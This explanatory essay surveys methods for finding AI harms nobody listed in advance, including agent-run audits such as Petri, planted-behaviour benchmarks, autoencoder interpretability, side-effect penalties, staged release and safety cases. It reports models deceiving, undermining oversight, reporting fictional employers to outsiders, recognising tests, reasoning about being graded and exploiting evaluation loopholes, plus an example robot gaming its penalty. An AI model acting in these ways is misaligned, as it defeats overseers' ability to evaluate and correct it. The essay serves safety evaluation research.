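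Calculator hacking was still hard to predict after it had been named. For a later model, GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

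## Searching AI systems for harms that are not on a list

Calculator hacking was a new form of misbehaviour, so it could not have been on a list of known faults before somebody noticed it. To find another new fault, evaluators need a situation in which it occurs, a way to observe it and a reason to count it as a fault. Several methods provide some of these without a list of harms, but people still choose many of the terms these methods use.

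### Audits run by AI agents

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI models to test other AI models. A researcher begins by writing a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). In one seed, an AI adviser at a wealth management firm finds a file showing that it will soon be instructed to favour risky investments. An auditor model turns the seed into a long conversation with the model being tested. The auditor plays the users and makes up the software tools and their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript, and researchers use the scores to decide which transcripts to read.

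Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Some models also tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies they worked for. To find out why, the researchers wrote scenarios in which the company's secret was explicitly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. Some models still tried to report it, though less often, which suggests they were partly following the conventions of a story. The broad search found the reporting, but people had to devise the experiment that helped explain it.

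People also have to think of the scenarios. According to Anthropic, current models are poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch, although they can produce many variations on one. It recommends naming the behaviour of interest in the seed, which gives the auditor more to work with but can make the auditor push the target unrealistically. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and advises people who write their own to draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. A harm that nobody has come close to imagining could still appear in one of these scenarios, but only by accident, because no seed would be aimed at it.

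Anthropic rewrote the seeds for Petri 2.0 and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages, so that targets would find it harder to recognise a test. Together these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The changes also hid the opportunities for misbehaviour among more mundane material, and some targets missed them. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The average on their measure of how well an audit passes for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

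The third version of Petri dates from May 2026, when an independent nonprofit took over the tool's development (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic describes an add-on for this version that can run tests inside the software that surrounds a model in real use.

### What the judge can score

The first version of Petri came with 36 scoring dimensions, including "user deception" and "self-preservation". Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 and lets users write more. These dimensions serve as a test oracle, and a search that was meant to be open-ended again relies on a fixed set of categories. A harm that fits none of the specific dimensions can be scored only under a general one, such as "misaligned behavior", which Anthropic designed as a catch-all for anything that might be concerning.

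Judges sometimes gave a transcript a high score for misaligned behaviour even when the instructions explicitly ruled it out. Anthropic attributes this to the judges having found something else worth highlighting. It added "distractor" dimensions, such as "disappointing behavior", where judges could record such findings instead, which makes the main score more accurate. Transcripts that a judge flags but cannot classify are also a good place to look for unlisted harms, so researchers searching for these harms should read the transcripts with high distractor scores.

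A catch-all still depends on which behaviour the judge scores as concerning. Anthropic used five models as judges, and one, o4-mini, consistently gave milder scores than the others. GPT-5 gave milder scores than other judges to models from its own developer, OpenAI. If a judge and a target share a blind spot, the judge will miss the behaviour, much as comparing compilers would miss an error they all shared.

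Some harms arise only across many conversations. Suppose a model gives such good advice that a hospital's staff gradually stop consulting one another. Every transcript might score well for helpfulness, and a judge that reads one transcript at a time would miss the harm even if it scored each one on more dimensions.

### Starting from a description or a planted fault

Other tools search automatically for examples of a fault that somebody has described. *SURF*, the tool in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), starts from a description such as "unwarranted rebuttals", tries prompts with different combinations of attributes, and concentrates on the combinations that produce the fault. An evaluator can use it to discover that a model contradicts users in unexpected circumstances, but must first think of unwarranted rebuttals as a fault to look for.

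*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditors. Experimenters plant an odd behaviour in a model and grade whether an auditing agent identifies it. A vague answer such as "the model is biased" doesn't count. Planting the behaviour gives the experimenters a correct answer to grade against, but it limits the test to behaviours they could describe. The agent is also told that there is something to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is.

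*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that needs less information. The auditor further trains a limited set of the model's parameters on a small, fixed collection of prompts and answers. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it and the collection doesn't closely match the behaviour. Someone must still recognise the behaviour when it appears. The method has worked in controlled settings, but researchers have yet to compare it properly with other ways of auditing.

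### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words to understand AI systems. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. A researcher who finds something in a model that responds to cheerful and gloomy text may call it "sentiment" and assume it matches the human idea. A new word would be a reminder that the two may differ.

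Chess provides evidence that machines can have concepts people lack. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns of play from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players. They taught these patterns to four grandmasters who had each won a world title, so in this case people could learn the machine's concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested a method that adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they adjusted only the numbers for the new word, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rest of the model didn't change, so it behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent.

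Researchers trained a new word to mean "varied". In a guessing game with the numbers from 1 to 9, a model called Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it found a randomly chosen target only about 20% of the time. Random guessing finds the target within ten guesses 69% of the time. Gemma's guesses became much more varied when the prompt included the new word.

Another word stood for Gemma's own idea of a good answer. The researchers trained the word on the answers that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When they asked for an answer that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe, which fits the low ratings it often gave to refusals. The word had only a modest effect on Gemma's ratings, which averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

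One objection is that people can always describe a machine's concept with the words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but reply that the description may be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant every time, and could not easily form "houseboat". This is a good reason to invent words, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. It shows that a new word can be useful even when existing terms can already define it, as with "glider" in the Game of Life.

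A later experiment supports the objection. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, then asked the model to describe each word in English. They replaced the new word in the prompt with that description, or with a single English synonym, and measured how far the model's answers moved towards the training examples.

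| Kind of answer | New word | English description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a description in ordinary English did almost as well as the new word, although it did much worse for one of the seven. A single existing word did badly.

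Gemma also offered an unexpected synonym, "lack", for a new word that meant a one-sentence answer. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened a different model's replies. An evaluator who read "lack" in a model's account of its behaviour would probably not think of brevity. So people can misread existing words even when those words are enough to control a model.

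The main limitation for finding harms is that somebody has to collect the examples first. The researchers knew they wanted flattering answers before they trained a word for flattery. The word for Gemma's idea of a good answer comes closer to discovery, because the examples depended on Gemma's ratings, but the researchers had already decided to ask about quality.

### Features that nobody specified

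OpenAI's researchers found a "toxic persona" feature using a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need a list of concepts. It learns a set of features that can accurately reconstruct a model's internal activity with only a few active at a time. People then work out what each feature responds to.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering concepts than for detecting ones that researchers have already chosen. In one study of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler methods. But they can produce possible answers to an open question, such as which concepts in a headline predict how many people will click on it.

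Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have picked it out beforehand as the answer, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher who has known the word "surprise" since childhood may learn that surprise predicts clicks. In such a case the tool supplies a connection, which is also what the makers of DDT were missing.

Labelling features also favours familiar concepts. Usually another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description, and researchers check how well the description predicts the feature's activity. If a feature tracks something with no short description in English, its label will score poorly, and a researcher could easily dismiss the feature as noise.

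In a test reported in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), researchers trained autoencoders on pictures that excluded one class, the tench (a kind of fish). They suggest that such tools may be able to detect unseen concepts, because a concept that the autoencoders' features capture unusually badly may be new. However, they put the tench pictures back when choosing which features to use, and someone looking for an unknown concept would have no labelled pictures of it.

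A newer tool describes a model's internal activity directly in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The researcher doesn't have to ask a particular question, so a description can contain a concept the researcher did not anticipate, as *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes.

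This has already helped auditors. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers found cases in which the model appeared to reason about being graded, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. In Bazzani and Mossing's own tests on a small model, Qwen3-8B, the descriptions often revealed information that the model could not report when asked, such as the native language of an essay's writer.

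The descriptions also contain many false claims, and applying the tool to every word of a long transcript takes too much computation. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims during a short final stage of training, which made the descriptions more accurate. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Longer training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks even as its reconstructions improved. A description can help to reconstruct the activity by repeating the text the model has just read, which doesn't help an auditor. The tool can only use existing words, so it may describe a concept that has no name with a misleading word such as "lack".

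### Penalties that need no list of harms

Designers can train an AI system to change its surroundings as little as possible, instead of looking for harmful behaviour. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room. Its designers cannot list everything it should leave alone, so they might penalise side effects in general.

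Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. It treats a side effect as a loss of options. Let S be the set of all states of the world, s the actual state and b a baseline state for comparison. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. The penalty is

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0),

which is the share of all states that the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

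Suppose a robot has to go from a door to a desk. Arriving earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.1. The short route takes two steps and breaks a vase, while the long route takes five and leaves the vase alone. With no other penalty, the robot scores 0.8 for the short route and 0.5 for the long one, so it breaks the vase.

If we describe the world by the robot's position and the state of the vase, there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. The baseline is a robot that stays at the door, which can still reach all four. After taking the short route, the robot can never again reach the two states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5 and the score falls to 0.3. The long route rules out no states and still scores 0.5, so the robot takes it and leaves the vase whole.

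The result depends on which variables the designers include. If they describe only the robot's position, breaking the vase rules out no state and the penalty disappears. If they describe the robot's position, the vase and a carpet on the long route, which the robot's wheels dent permanently, there are eight states. From the door, the robot could reach all of them except the one where it is at the desk with both the vase and the carpet undamaged. Either route cuts these seven reachable states to four, so each gets a penalty of 3/8 = 0.375.

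| Variables | Score for the short route | Score for the long route | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.8 | 0.5 | Breaks the vase |
| Position, vase | 0.3 | 0.5 | Spares the vase |
| Position, vase, carpet | 0.425 | 0.125 | Breaks the vase |

If the description of the room includes the carpet, a dent in it counts as much as a broken vase. The designers could give the vase more weight, but then they would be telling the robot which changes are harmful. They also cannot avoid the choice by describing everything, because hardly any movement of dust or air can be exactly undone. If the same method were applied to a refrigerant, a description of only the kitchen would give no penalty for releasing the gas, while a description of every molecule would penalise almost any refrigerator.

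Choosing the baseline also requires judgement. If the designers compare the world with how it was at the start, the robot gets a penalty when somebody else paints a wall, and so has a reason to stop them. Comparing it with a world in which the robot had done nothing removes that reason, but can give the robot a reason to undo its own work. Suppose its task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken. If the penalty counts every difference from that outcome, the robot can reduce the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that step. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but designers then have to predict the delayed effects of each action, which for CFCs would have meant looking decades ahead.

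Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a related method, attainable utility preservation. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The goals can be random, so nobody needs to know which ones matter. In 2020 they tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on the Game of Life, and found that a penalty based on just one randomly generated goal reduced the damage an agent did to existing patterns. But that goal depended on what the agent could observe, so changes outside its observations could not affect the penalty.

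The best-known demonstrations of both methods used small grid worlds and games. Applying the methods to an agent that writes code and sends email would require estimating what each action makes possible or impossible, which is far harder. Developers can instead give current agents explicit restrictions and test whether they obey, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

### Finding harms after release

*Chunky Post-Training* observes that developers usually encounter the full range of a model's failures only after release, when many different people use it. Staged release is meant to limit the harm done while these failures are being discovered. In 2019 OpenAI released four versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest, and watched for misuse between releases.

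Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 within a week. A company offers its product to 1,000 people in the first week, 100,000 in the second and 500 million in the third. It will probably see no cases in the first week and about ten in the second. If it recognises those cases and stops the release, about ten people suffer harm instead of 50,000. But if the harm takes six months to appear, all 500 million people will have the product before the first case, and releasing it in stages will have protected nobody.

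Staged release also provides a comparison group of people who don't yet have the product. If hospital admissions rise only among people who have it, investigators can suspect the product without any idea of how it causes harm. They still need to have recorded admissions. The comparison also fails when the harm spreads to everyone, as it did when chemicals used in refrigerators damaged the ozone layer.

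Discovering a harm after release helps only if there is still time to act. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in days, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, point out that some harms cannot be undone if people notice them too late. If the first sign of a fault is a catastrophe, a gradual release can only delay it. Release may also be too late to start looking, since agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems while still in testing.

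Limits that reduce a harm whatever its exact cause, as lifeboats do, are therefore worth more when the harm is irreversible. Bliss and colleagues give the example of a product that collects personal data only from users who agree. If someone later breaks into the database by a method nobody foresaw, they can steal less data.

### Hazards in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and some AI companies have included it in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the AI versions with established practice. In other industries, engineers identify hazards at the start, reduce the risks throughout development and update the case until the system goes out of service. Many proposals for AI instead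 concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not because test planes don't crash.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which hazards an AI safety case should cover, or who should decide. One influential proposal considers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal counts as a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level.

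Their own illustrative case has the same difficulty. Its main claim is that an AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and it supports this by showing that developers have controlled two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that behaves well in training while pursuing another goal. As in other hazard reviews that work by elimination, controlling the listed dangers supports the main claim only if the list is complete. The example is not meant to be a full case, but a longer list would have the same problem, because the developers' only evidence that it was complete would be a record of how they had searched.

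### What European rules require

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and evaluate further risks that monitoring reveals after release. The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable" on its own, so the scope of the duty depends on whose knowledge counts. In 1973 an atmospheric chemist might have foreseen the loss of ozone, but a refrigeration engineer probably would not. A court that considered only what the engineer could foresee would reward companies for not consulting chemists. Bliss and colleagues hold developers responsible for "willfully unforeseen" harms, which a proper analysis would have revealed if anyone had carried one out.

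The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks under five broad headings, including public health and society as a whole, using what they know about their own model and similar ones. Their tests must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour, but the code doesn't require them to prove that they have found every risk.

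The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, describes a gap between how models perform in pre-release tests and what they do in real use. It also reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities that are already on their lists.
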